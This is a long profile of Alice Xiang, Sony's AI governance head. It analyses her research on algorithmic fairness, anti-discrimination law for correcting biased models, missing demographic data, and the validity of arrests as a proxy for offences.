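# Alice Xiang: from law and statistics to AI ethics and governance at Sony

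## Education, posts and collaborators

Alice Xiang is a lawyer and statistician who works on AI ethics and governance. She holds two jobs at Sony. As Global Head of AI Governance and a vice president, she runs the office that sets rules for how Sony's businesses build and use AI and checks whether they comply. As Lead Research Scientist at Sony AI, the group's research division, she runs a lab that publishes on bias and on the data used in AI systems. Before Sony, she led research on fairness, transparency and accountability at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil-society groups.

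Most of her publications deal with algorithmic bias. She uses the term broadly to mean that a machine-learning system (software that learns patterns from data) systematically performs worse for some groups of people or penalises them. In Sony AI's *Launching our AI Ethics Research Flagship* (2021), Xiang retold the famous case of a tool that estimates whether American defendants will reoffend. ProPublica reporters found in 2016 that the tool was twice as likely to wrongly label African American defendants as high-risk. Researchers then proved that some common measures of fairness are incompatible with one another.

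A made-up example shows why. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In group A it flags 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who would not reoffend (40%). In group B it flags 20 people, including 8 of the 80 who would not reoffend (10%). Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to group A. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no errors, someone has to choose which kind of equality matters.

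To notice any of this, a developer needs to know who belongs to which group. Protected class variables record membership of groups that anti-discrimination law protects, such as those defined by race or sex. The developer also needs a fairness benchmark, which is a labelled dataset for checking whether a model works equally well for different groups, rather than for training it. Xiang has repeatedly encountered problems with both in her research. The law may restrict the use of protected class variables, companies often don't have them, and many of the available image benchmarks consist of photographs used without permission.

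### Economics, data science and law

Xiang earned a bachelor's degree in economics and a master's in statistics at Harvard, then a master's in development economics at Oxford. According to AI Magazine's *The AI Interview* (2026), she was mainly interested early on in applying empirical methods to data about people, which drew her towards machine learning. She joined a technology company as a data scientist and was building her first commercial model there in 2014.

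She described that model ten years later in *Sights on AI* (2024), Sony AI's series of interviews with its researchers. She knew that her data had biases and lacked broad representation, but she had no systematic way to find and address those biases, and no guidelines existed for a developer in her position. She worried that the model would amplify the data's problems. She also said that she had often felt like an outsider as a Chinese American growing up in mostly white parts of the United States, and later in male-dominated fields, and she did not want her own technology to marginalise people in the same way.

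With no statistical procedure for dealing with the model's bias, Xiang went to Yale Law School to learn how policymaking could create guardrails around new technologies. Her account is a recollection, and she names neither the company nor the model, so outsiders can't judge how serious the bias was. The general picture is still plausible. A few computer scientists had published on fair classification before 2014, but a theoretical paper is not much help to someone with a product to ship, and the ProPublica investigation, to which Xiang traces much of the literature, did not appear until 2016.

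She earned her law degree, a Juris Doctor, at Yale. She has also worked as legal counsel to technology companies, according to her official Sony AI profile, *Alice Xiang*, which lists neither the companies nor the years.

### The Partnership on AI

Xiang describes her job at the Partnership on AI as her first in AI ethics. The organisation studies and formulates best practices for AI, and its members include many of the companies whose practices it studies. Its staff page, *Meet the Team*, which appears to date from after her departure, lists board members from Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and from the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation and the advocacy group PolicyLink. Xiang sat on the leadership team and headed a group of researchers from several disciplines. She was there by September 2019, when a paper appeared with that affiliation.

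*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) makes good use of the Partnership's access to companies. Explainability is a loose name for techniques that help people understand why a model behaves as it does. Advocates had promoted these techniques as a route to transparency, so that a rejected borrower, for example, could learn the reason. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues investigated whether organisations actually used them for that purpose. They concentrated on "local" techniques, which explain one prediction at a time and so ought to be the most useful to the person affected.

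The team drew on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Fiddler Labs, a start-up where one team member worked, led the first set, hour-long conversations with around twenty data scientists in technology and finance who were not yet using explanations, to learn what they would want from explanations. The second and more important set covered about thirty people at some twenty organisations, most of them Partnership members. The interviewers asked which techniques each organisation used, in what setting and for whom. About a third of the interviewees in this set were executives, half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who had consulted for industry.

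The main users of explanations were the engineers who had built the models, who used them to debug and to check that a model relied on sensible inputs. Of the eight deployments tabulated, five served engineers, three served specialists such as loan officers or content moderators, and none served the person whose loan or insurance was at stake.

The most popular technique scored each of the model's inputs by importance, usually with Shapley values. This method, which comes from game theory, treats the inputs as players in a cooperative game and the prediction as their winnings, which it divides among them by a fixed rule. The computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so practitioners approximate them. A firm that worked with lenders could produce statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Risk analysts reviewed these statements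 before launch, and customer-support staff could use them, but the firm did not yet show them to borrowers directly.

Bhatt and colleagues found several reasons for holding back. Explanations often clashed with the judgement of domain experts, sometimes because the model had picked up a misleading correlation in the data. For example, a system meant to detect raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks tend to be smiling. Some methods were too slow, including one that an insurer wanted to use to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium. When the insurer let it run, it mostly picked out the same few unusual drivers for everybody. Explanations can also leak information about the training data.

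Another technique, the counterfactual explanation, looks better suited to ordinary people. Given a model f and a person's data x, it searches for the nearest alternative c that changes the decision, so that f(c) ≠ f(x). For example, it might show that a rejected loan applicant would have been approved with $5,000 more income. But the nearest alternative may be one that no real person could reach. The authors advised organisations to identify who needs an explanation and ask those people what they need it for before choosing a technique.

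The study's numbers are approximate, the interviewees described their own practice, and the sample leans towards organisations that had already joined a body for responsible AI. Several authors worked for companies with a stake in the subject, and one case study features a method that two of them had helped to invent. But most of these biases would favour a more positive picture than the one the team reported. If Partnership members were not showing explanations to the people affected, less interested companies probably weren't either. The interviews are from 2019 or earlier, though, and cover uses such as credit scoring and image classification, so we can learn little from them about how companies explain chatbots today.

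Xiang also co-authored *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020), which reported on a closed, day-long workshop where academics, industry experts, legal scholars and policymakers compared case studies and tried to agree on a shared vocabulary.

Umang Bhatt, a research fellow at the Partnership, was first author of both explainability papers. McKane Andrus, a staff researcher there, later led a study with Xiang, Elena Spitzer and Jeffrey Brown of why companies lack the demographic data they need to detect bias. Brown was also first author of a paper with Xiang on why people with minoritised identities leave AI teams. According to her curriculum vitae, Inioluwa Deborah Raji was a research fellow from June 2019 to January 2020, working on transparency standards and the legal conditions for deploying AI. She and Xiang wrote about whether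 computer scientists' definitions of fairness fit the law. Xiang took up a related legal question with Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford. She also worked with Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and others to examine whether an arrest is a valid stand-in for an offence.

Outside her main employment, Xiang was a visiting scholar at the Yau Mathematical Sciences Center of Tsinghua University in Beijing before May 2021. She taught a course there called Algorithmic Fairness, Causal Inference, and the Law. Causal inference is the set of statistical methods for estimating what causes an outcome, as opposed to what merely accompanies it. It is relevant to the law because a claim of discrimination is often a claim about what caused a decision. In 2022 she was one of four general co-chairs of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), with Charles Isbell, Seth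 Lazar and Alice Oh (ACM FAccT, 2022). FAccT is the leading meeting in her field, and she and Bhatt had presented their interview study there two years earlier. The 2022 conference was held online and in Seoul, where the in-person meeting ran from 21 to 24 June.

### Two jobs at Sony

The evidence suggests that Xiang moved to Sony around the end of 2020, or a little later, and that Sony AI announced its ethics lab in May 2021. In her 2024 interview she said the lab was created in 2020, perhaps because Sony AI itself dates from that year. But *Algorithmic Fairness with Alice Xiang*, an Intel on AI podcast episode of 16 December 2020, still gives her title at the Partnership. Podcasts can come out weeks after the recording, so she could have started at Sony in the last days of 2020. In the launch post of 12 May 2021, she wrote that she had "recently joined" and that Sony AI "will be launching"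 ethics as its fourth flagship research area.

Her first Sony title was Senior Research Scientist, and she soon took on a governance job. By 8 March 2022, Lopez Research's *Alice Xiang of Sony AI on the Importance of AI Ethics* (2022) described her as both head of the AI Ethics Office of Sony Group Corporation and leader of the research flagship. She was Global Head of AI Ethics for some years and became Global Head of AI Governance around the end of 2025. AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) used the new title on 4 December, but a Sony AI press release (2025) used the old one a week later. The work seems to be much the same under either title. TWIML's *Alice Xiang*, a biography with the older title, already describes her as managing the team that assesses AI across Sony's business units.

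Xiang has described her first task at Sony as building its AI ethics initiatives from the ground up. That fits the lab, but Sony already had principles and a committee before she joined. It released its AI Ethics Guidelines in September 2018. Sony's slides list seven headings: better lives and a better society, dialogue with stakeholders, products people can use with confidence, privacy, fairness, transparency, and developing AI together with training people. These are so general that almost nobody would object to them, but almost no engineer would know from them what to do differently.

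Later slides from Sony's AI Ethics Office show how the company tried to close that gap. Since 2019 a committee has reviewed planned uses of AI and made recommendations. In 2021 Sony added an ethics assessment to the existing quality management system for its electronics, and it planned to extend the assessment to finance and entertainment.

Xiang's governance and research work inform each other. Her governance office receives fairness assessments from business and research teams, which show it the problems developers can't solve with their existing tools, and the lab can then work on those problems. Sony released FHIBE, the lab's consent-based image benchmark, to its own staff before the public. Xiang told AIhub that several teams had used it to check their models and that it had begun "popping up" in the assessments. This arrangement helps keep the research relevant, and a rule is more useful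 when the people who wrote it can also supply a way to comply. In her 2024 interview, Xiang said that the close connection between compliance and research made it easier to turn findings into guidance, though she added that best practice in so young a field is still being researched.

The same closeness raises a question of independence. Sony pays Xiang to judge its AI and to publish research on how companies ought to behave, and this work can delay products or embarrass the people who made them. Rakova and co-authors (2020) pointed out that responsible-AI work has to happen "within —or around —existing corporate structures". This arrangement ended badly at Google, where Timnit Gebru, co-lead of the Ethical AI research team, lost her job in December 2020. According to DAIR, the institute she founded afterwards, Google fired her for raising issues of discrimination in the workplace; Google's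 position was that she had resigned.

That is not evidence of interference at Sony. The company is more likely to influence the choice of subject. Sony's businesses include music, film and games, and Xiang's lab now lists the protection of creators' rights among its aims. Such research may well be worth doing whoever pays for it, but a company with large catalogues of songs and films has reason to like it. Outsiders can test part of her work by running a suitable model on FHIBE and seeing whether the results hold, but the public has to rely on Sony's own account of its internal product assessments.

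Xiang's co-authors and research both changed when she moved from the Partnership to Sony. At the Partnership she worked largely through interviews and legal analysis, while most of her papers at Sony concern computer vision and how datasets are made. Jerone Andrews, a research scientist at Sony AI, is her most frequent collaborator there and led work on responsible data curation and on describing faces without sorting people into fixed categories. Dora Zhao was first author of a paper on how image models amplify bias across several attributes at once, and of another on measuring dataset diversity, which won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Zhao and Morgan Klaus Scheuerman also worked with Xiang on interviews with 30 people who build datasets, and Scheuerman then led a paper on collecting training data responsibly for very large models. William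 Thong's main work with Xiang was a measure of apparent skin colour that goes beyond a single scale from light to dark. Orestis Papakyriakopoulos worked with her on how to document speech datasets and, with Wiebke Hutiri, on the harm synthetic voices can do.

### Honours

Xiang appeared on the list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics in 2021. In February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum gave her its Privacy Papers for Policymakers Award for *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, an essay on how AI reflects the patterns of society and the worldviews of its makers (Sony AI, 2025). AI Magazine's *Top100 Women 2026* (2026) ranks her 38th.

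Xiang's best-known honour came in December 2025, when the journal *Nature* named her one of its "Ones to Watch" for 2026 in recognition of FHIBE. Her Sony profile describes her as one of "Nature's Top 10 Scientists to Watch", which confuses two lists. Nature's 10 lists people who shaped science in 2025, and Xiang is not among the ten named in Nature Asia's *Nature's 10* (2025). The "Ones to Watch" are a separate group published alongside it, which also included the Australian oncologist Georgina Long, as Scimex's *From the deep sea to distant galaxies* (2025) noted. *Nature*'s citation also contains a mistake. It credits Xiang with showing that "it is possible to train AI models" on an ethically sourced image dataset, but FHIBE is a fairness benchmark, and Xiang had confirmed to AIhub that it is meant for testing models, not training them.

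## Whether anti-discrimination law allows correcting a biased algorithm

Most methods for reducing algorithmic bias use protected class variables or proxies for them, but American judges have grown suspicious of decisions that take race into account. Xiang examined this conflict in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (*Tennessee Law Review*, 2021). She feared that a court could find a biased model lawful because it doesn't use race, then find the corrected version unlawful because it does.

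The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) nearly wrote something like this into federal regulation. In August 2019 it proposed a rule on disparate impact, the US legal doctrine covering neutral rules that disproportionately harm one group. A landlord or lender could have defeated such a claim at the outset by showing that its model did not rely materially on close proxies for protected classes and that it predicted credit risk or another legitimate outcome. HUD set no minimum accuracy, so nearly any working model would have met the second condition, and it did not say how closely a proxy had to track race to count as "close". This defence would have been part of the first federal regulation to define illegal discrimination by an algorithm. HUD dropped it from the final rule in September 2020, saying it was "premature" to address algorithms more directly.

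The safe harbour therefore never protected anyone, and when Xiang wrote, no court had decided a case about correcting a biased algorithm. But HUD's approach was not unusual. Federal credit law already barred lenders from considering protected traits, and some companies were avoiding demographic data because they feared liability.

### Why a developer needs group labels

Removing protected class variables from a model's inputs, an approach called fairness through unawareness, rarely prevents discrimination. A large dataset contains many variables that each correlate slightly with race or sex, and together they can predict it well. Amazon did not design its experimental résumé filter to weigh features related to gender, but the filter learned from past hiring to mark down graduates of women's colleges. It also lowered an applicant's score for "women's chess club", although it raised the score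 for "chess club".

Withholding a protected attribute from a model can also distort the variables that remain. Xiang imagines a model that predicts mortality, built from data in which women die at a much lower rate than men. If the developer leaves out sex but includes weight, weight will partly stand in for sex and look more important than it is. In another hypothetical, reckless drivers like red cars because they are flashy, while many Asian drivers choose red because it is lucky. An insurer that ignored race would overcharge those Asian drivers. It could treat them more fairly and predict accidents better by letting the effect of a red car on predicted risk vary by race.

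Without group labels, a developer may not notice the bias. The standard example is the risk tool COMPAS. ProPublica correctly reported that its false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had labelled high-risk, differed between Black and white defendants. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

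The arithmetic explains how. Let p be the share of a group that police re-arrest, t the share of those re-arrests that the tool catches, and v the share of flagged people whom police do re-arrest. Then:

false positive rate = t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

When t and v are 60% in both groups, the rate depends only on p, which is why the earlier example has 40% for group A and 10% for group B.

Scale that example up to 1,000 people in each group, with 500 re-arrests in group A and 200 in group B. A developer without group labels would see only the totals. The tool flags 700 people, 420 of them correctly, and wrongly flags 280 of the 1,300 who had no re-arrest, or about 22%. She could not tell that 200 of those 280 mistakes fell on group A. Suppose she found out and wanted a 10% rate there too. Raising the threshold for everyone would lower group B's rate as well, so she would need a separate threshold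 for group A, and would have to know who belongs to it. The correction also has a price. To keep 60% of her flags correct, she could flag only 125 people in group A, and would catch 75 of its 500 re-arrests instead of 300. (Since an arrest is a poor proxy for an offence, it is also unclear how much those 500 re-arrests say about crime.)

### The legal doctrines

Two principles compete in anti-discrimination law. Under anti-classification, treating people differently by protected class is itself discrimination, whatever the purpose. Under anti-subordination, the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that means taking group membership into account. The Supreme Court has moved towards anti-classification. In *Adarand* (1995) it held that every racial classification by government must pass strict scrutiny, including one meant to help a disadvantaged group. The government must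 show that it has a compelling interest and that the measure is narrowly tailored to serve it.

Strict scrutiny comes from the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which binds only government bodies. Private companies must follow statutes such as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. A worker can allege disparate treatment, meaning that the employer treated people differently because of a protected trait, or disparate impact. Unequal results alone don't decide a disparate-impact case, because the employer can respond that the practice is a business necessity. The worker then has to show that a less discriminatory practice would serve the business equally well.

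In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, Xiang and Raji (2019) complained that computer scientists often use these terms loosely. Many papers equate disparate treatment with having race as an input, and disparate impact with any difference in outcomes. But disparate treatment usually depends on intent, which software does not have. Xiang and Raji also pointed out that the law protects majority groups too, and that white men brought many of the landmark cases. Researchers who define fairness with minorities in mind should consider how a white plaintiff could use their definition. The short workshop paper relies on examples, including some of the field's most influential papers, and does not measure how common the mistakes are.

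In her 2021 article, Xiang shows how an employer might successfully defend a biased résumé filter. Suppose the filter predicts performance reviews and favours computer science degrees, which mostly men hold. If a rejected woman claims disparate treatment, the employer can say that it rejected her because of her economics degree. If she claims disparate impact, the employer can say that the filter serves a legitimate business aim. She would then have to produce a less biased filter that works as well, which Xiang thinks is very difficult because reducing bias generally makes a filter less accurate.

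That is probably too pessimistic. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the law professor Pauline Kim collects research showing that equally accurate models often make different predictions about the same person, so a developer usually has several models to choose from. She also describes a health-care algorithm that used spending as a proxy for need and therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. When researchers had a model predict chronic conditions instead, the racial disparity shrank substantially, and the new model was similarly predictive.

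*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the case that has most worried developers. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because using them would have meant promoting no Black candidates. The Supreme Court called this disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact suit. Some scholars concluded that a developer who finds bias in a trained model may not correct it. Xiang and Kim both read the case more narrowly. The firefighters had spent time and money studying for the exam, whereas job applicants don't study for a résumé filter. The Court also did not object that the exam's designers had oversampled minority firefighters in their preparatory research. The narrow reading seems right, but courts have not yet tested it in a case about an algorithm.

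### Asking what the variable does

Xiang proposes that courts ask what effect a protected class variable has on the result, rather than whether the variable is present. She begins with the wording of the statutes, which forbid decisions made "because of" a protected trait. In *Texas v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the case that HUD wanted its rule to reflect, the Supreme Court also required "robust causality" before a disparate-impact claim could go ahead. Courts therefore already look for causation, and judges have some experience with statistical evidence of it.

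This is true, but it conflates the question of whether the trait caused the decision, which the words "because of" raise, with the question of whether the defendant's policy caused the disparity, which *Inclusive Communities* raises. A method that answers one may not answer the other. In the same opinion, the Supreme Court urged courts to prefer race-neutral remedies, and Xiang concedes in a footnote that this creates complications for algorithms.

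Causal inference compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Y(a) is the decision a person receives when the decision-maker perceives them as a member of group a, and Y(b) is the decision they receive when perceived as a member of group b. If the two differ while everything else about the person stays the same, the decision depended on group membership. Researchers can observe only one of the two, so they have to estimate the other. The best way is an experiment, such as sending employers matching résumés under names that suggest different races and comparing callback rates.

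Without an experiment, a company has to model the missing outcomes. Suppose it discovers that its managers promoted women less often than men with the same reviews, qualifications and experience. An algorithm trained on those decisions would repeat the pattern. The company could instead model how the managers judged men, apply that standard to the women's records, and train its algorithm on the promotions that would have resulted. This would use sex to correct the data, without programming the algorithm to prefer women in later decisions. Xiang concludes that this kind of use offsets discrimination and is arguably neutral, and that courts should distinguish it from uses that make a disparity worse.

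This last step is the weakest. Since *Adarand*, courts have applied strict scrutiny to racial classifications even when their purpose is benign, and a man who missed a promotion could argue that the company altered its data because of sex. Xiang replies that the *Adarand* majority described strict scrutiny as a way to distinguish permissible uses of race from impermissible ones. On that reading, causal evidence could help a government body pass the test. This claim is more modest than saying that the correction is neutral and needs no test, but it is also more plausible.

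Some scholars, including Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu, doubt that race can be a cause in this sense. They argue that race is not separate from where people live, how they grow up and how others treat them. If a statistician holds all of that constant, it is unclear what switching a person's race would change.

Xiang proposes changing how the decision-maker perceives a person's gender or race, rather than the trait itself. Researchers can study whether a company would have hired a woman if it had taken her for a man, though this is difficult. There may be no answer to whether it would have hired her if she had been born male, since her education and career might have been entirely different. Changing the perception works well for a résumé, where one employer reads one name, but less well for arrest records, which reflect years of decisions by many people. For those, Xiang suggests estimating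 what arrest rates would have been without disproportionate policing of minority neighbourhoods, which does not require imagining anyone as a different race. A court would still have to find this hypothetical estimate credible.

She also favours causal methods because she finds the alternatives worse:

- **Disparate learning processes** use protected class variables in training but withhold them when the model makes decisions. Xiang objects that this mainly hides the use of race, and can make the model both less accurate and less fair. A judge who distrusts race as an input may distrust it in the training data as well.
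- **Group fairness** equalises outcomes or error rates between groups, which looks to a court like racial balancing. It can also miss serious unfairness. Suppose Black men, Black women, white men and white women are equally numerous and all have a 50% chance of reoffending. A tool that detains every Black man and every white woman, and releases everyone else, has equal false positive rates by race and by sex. Checking every combination of ten yes-or-no traits would mean comparing 1,024 groups, many of them tiny.
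- **Individual fairness** requires similar treatment for similar people, so somebody has to define similarity. If the definition relies on test scores that understate minority students' ability, it will carry the same bias.

Xiang also criticizes most causal methods in computer science. The developer typically draws a diagram of which variables influence which, then removes the effects of seemingly unfair paths from race to the outcome. But people disagree about whether a test score, for example, is a fair path or a biased one, and a court might not leave that choice to a developer. A similar objection applies to her own proposal, since somebody has to decide which past bias to undo. The advantage of her proposal is that the developer must state the assumptions openly, so the other side can challenge them.

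### Whether a correction counts as affirmative action

A year earlier, Ho and Xiang (2020) had offered a narrower defence in *Affirmative Algorithms*. They accepted that courts would probably treat most bias corrections by government as affirmative action, and asked which affirmative-action cases suited algorithms best. The university admissions cases suited them badly. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down the University of Michigan's undergraduate system, which gave minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale, but upheld the "holistic" review at its law school. An algorithm cannot be holistic in that way because any weight it gives to race is a number.

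In government contracting, by contrast, courts had allowed explicit numbers. An agency could adjust the bids of minority-owned firms in their favour, or aim to award them 5% of contracts, if it had strong evidence of discrimination it had played a part in. That evidence usually includes a study comparing minority-owned firms' share of qualified businesses with their share of contracts. Ho and Xiang apply this approach to Michigan. If preferences for the children of alumni had cost minority applicants an average of 20 points, then a 20-point correction would have an empirical basis. Most fairness methods let the developer choose the size of a correction, but here the measured harm would determine it.

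Ho and Xiang concede that the doctrine is unstable and that their approach leaves much bias uncorrected. An agency that trains a hiring model on a technology company's data may be unable to trace the bias to its own conduct. A developer who spots a problem before launch may have no past discrimination to cite.

Kim thinks they started with the wrong question. A court should first ask whether a correction discriminates against anyone, and the developer should have to justify it as affirmative action only if it does. A developer who discards supervisors' ratings because they undervalue equally productive Black employees has removed an unfair advantage, and white applicants have no right to keep it. The same goes for collecting more data about an under-represented group or choosing a fairer outcome to predict. At the other extreme, selecting a fixed percentage from each racial group probably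 breaks the law.

It is less certain whether models that use race to make predictions are lawful, but Kim believes that some are. If unstable housing predicts reoffending less well for Black defendants than for white ones, a model that accounts for this difference does not simply favour one race. Courts have accepted race-conscious steps outside computing. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a federal appeals court found that an employer had not discriminated against a man by advertising nationally to attract a diverse pool of applicants, even though he then faced more competition.

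Kim also rejects the simplest causal test, changing an applicant's race in the model and seeing whether the result changes. The right comparison is with the model the developer would have built without considering race, but there is more than one such model. Even removing one person's record from the training data can change someone else's result. This criticism does not fully apply to Xiang's proposal, because she too distinguishes changing reality from changing an entry in a dataset.

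Kim is persuasive about data and target variables, where a developer can often remove bias without judging any applicant by race. She is also right that Ho and Xiang's route requires agencies to volunteer proof of their own discrimination, which few will do when it could expose them to lawsuits. Her argument about causation is weaker, because a company that corrects an existing model will often still have the old version, and a rejected applicant's lawyers could run both and compare the results.

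### Changes since 2023

The Supreme Court has since overturned much of the legal basis for these arguments. In June 2023, it ruled in *SFFA v. Harvard* against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Xiang's suggestions for how an admissions algorithm might lawfully pursue diversity are now largely obsolete. Ho and Xiang's choice of contracting over admissions looks better, because the majority still accepted remedying specific, identified and unlawful discrimination as a compelling interest. But that route has narrowed as well. Within weeks of the ruling, a federal court in Tennessee barred the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain minority groups were disadvantaged when it admitted firms to a contracting programme.

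The ruling also makes Kim's uncertain cases riskier. The majority described admissions as zero-sum, meaning that an advantage for some applicants disadvantages others. A lawyer could argue the same about a model that ranks candidates for a fixed number of jobs. Repairing data or predicting a fairer outcome still looks safer, because neither requires the employer to weigh an individual's race.

Legislators were meanwhile moving towards more correction of biased algorithms. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, surveys 75 state and federal bills from January 2022 to September 2024. The most common approach to AI bias was to require companies to test or audit their systems, or to adjust them based on the results. Meta had already agreed to a similar measure after the government sued it in 2022 over housing advertisements. It added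 a second system that rebalanced who saw the advertisements. Such measures resemble disparate-impact law, which has looked more vulnerable to constitutional challenge since *SFFA*. The chapter argues for reading *Ricci* and *SFFA* narrowly enough to permit these measures.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for recipients of federal funds that December, and in January 2026 HUD proposed deleting its own disparate-impact rule, to which the 2019 safe harbour would have been an exception. But the president cannot repeal a statute by order. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it.

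Companies therefore have much less to fear from government disparate-impact suits than they did in 2021, and Xiang had counted that fear among their incentives to correct their models. Her main warning is now more pressing, because a company that leaves a biased model alone runs less risk from federal agencies, while one that uses race to correct it can still face a claim of disparate treatment. For a company that wants to correct its model, Kim's distinction is more immediately useful than Xiang's causal test, because the company can repair its data or change what the model predicts without asking a judge to accept a new method of proof.

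## Measuring bias when personal data is missing or sensitive

A company can repair its data only if it knows which groups its model is failing, and many companies don't. To learn why, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, including Xiang, interviewed 38 practitioners at 26 organisations for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020). Thirty-four of them worked at for-profit technology companies, and about 80% worked in the United States. Ten were engineers, data scientists or similar, nine led larger teams, and seven managed products. The others were four researchers, four outside consultants, and four legal or policy staff.

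Almost all of the practitioners described getting access to demographic data as a serious obstacle. Companies that collected their own data usually knew people's age and gender. Few practitioners outside hiring, health care and parts of finance had data on race, so most did not test for racial bias.

### Why companies lack the data

European privacy law gives extra protection to data about race, as a "special category", but not to data about age or gender. Few interviewees thought the law banned collecting racial data outright, but their legal teams, even at American companies, preferred to avoid the risk. American credit law required mortgage lenders to record borrowers' race but largely barred other lenders from doing so, even though regulators expected both to avoid discrimination.

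Lenders without the data often infer it from a borrower's surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 60% of people with the borrower's surname are Black and 40% are white, and that 3 in 10,000 Black Americans live in the borrower's area, compared with 1 in 10,000 white Americans. The probability that the borrower is Black is then 0.6 × 3 / (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1), or about 82%. A lender can use such probabilities to compare groups, but the probabilities are least reliable for people whose name or neighbourhood is unusual for their group. The engineers whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed never saw even these estimates. A separate compliance team tested their finished models and sent back any it found discriminatory. This separation made the test harder to game but left the engineers unsure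 what they had done wrong.

Companies outside regulated industries feared that finding bias without a plan to fix it would create evidence for a future plaintiff. Using group labels to correct the bias also carried legal risk. Some practitioners had to show that a fairness project would help meet a commercial target, and dropped it when they couldn't. Others expected users to be suspicious. When one social media team asked its users whether they would share more about themselves, the users wanted to know what the company would then stop showing them. A few practitioners did not trust their own employers to use the data only for its intended purpose.

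Andrus and colleagues nevertheless warn against simply making the data easier to collect. Standard categories can misdescribe people, and a company may record a disparity without doing anything about it. They point to the arguments over racial data during the Covid-19 pandemic, when critics feared that statistics without a commitment to act would encourage people to blame disadvantaged communities for their own ill health. The data can help when somebody acts on it. One health-care organisation's model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff investigated and found that part of the problem was a lack of information about the infection in Spanish. They would have missed this if they had deleted the language field to make the model "fair".

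Most of the interviewees already worked on fairness, and the team found many of them through its own contacts, so the study can't be used to estimate how common each barrier is. Only four interviewees were legal or policy staff, so the evidence about company lawyers comes mainly from colleagues whose requests they reviewed. But people in very different industries reported the barriers, and it is hard to see why so many would invent them.

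### When the recorded outcome is skewed

Even a developer who knows everyone's race may be measuring the wrong outcome. Risk tools such as COMPAS learn from records of re-arrest, which omit people who reoffend without being caught. Some criminologists regard arrests for violent crime as a fairly unbiased proxy for offending, since officers have less discretion over them than over drug or traffic arrests. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues tested this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using incidents that police in 16 American states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept the roughly 3.5 million cases with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white.

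| Offence | Incidents | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

In Tennessee, recorded simple assaults led to an arrest less often when the offender was Black, and much of this gap comes from geography. In Memphis, 89% of recorded offenders were Black and 26% of these offences led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57% of offenders were Black and the arrest rate was 54%. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's cases with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white one. If police had arrested 26% of offenders in Memphis and 54% in the rest of the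 state, regardless of race, the gap would have been about 13 percentage points, compared with the actual 20.

The team then used logistic regression to compare similar crimes, adjusting for factors such as the victim's race and injuries, the weapon, whether the two people knew each other, and the police agency. The odds of arrest were about 27% higher for white offenders in robberies, but only 3% to 4% higher in assaults. For rape and murder, the difference was not statistically significant. Fogliato and colleagues distrusted even these estimates because the effect of the offender's race changed size and sometimes direction when they refitted the model on different parts of the data. The estimated odds of arrest were usually higher for white offenders when the victim was white, but this difference was smaller or reversed when the victim was Black. This suggests that there is no single "effect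 of race", although earlier researchers had often reported one from similar models.

The authors offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data can't show which is right, and differences in how agencies record crimes may also play a part. The data leave out unreported crimes and count most Hispanic people as white. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes.

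A risk tool can be badly wrong here without anyone noticing. Suppose two men, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 40% chance of committing another simple assault. At the local arrest rates, their chances of re-arrest are about 10% and 22%, so a tool that predicts re-arrest perfectly would rate the man in Nashville as about twice as dangerous. It would also underrate people likely to commit rape, since few rapes lead to an arrest. In her legal work, Xiang had suggested estimating what arrest records would look like without biased policing. That is difficult with the FBI data in this study, which don't identify offenders, so researchers can't follow one person's crimes and arrests over time.

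### Being seen and being mis-seen

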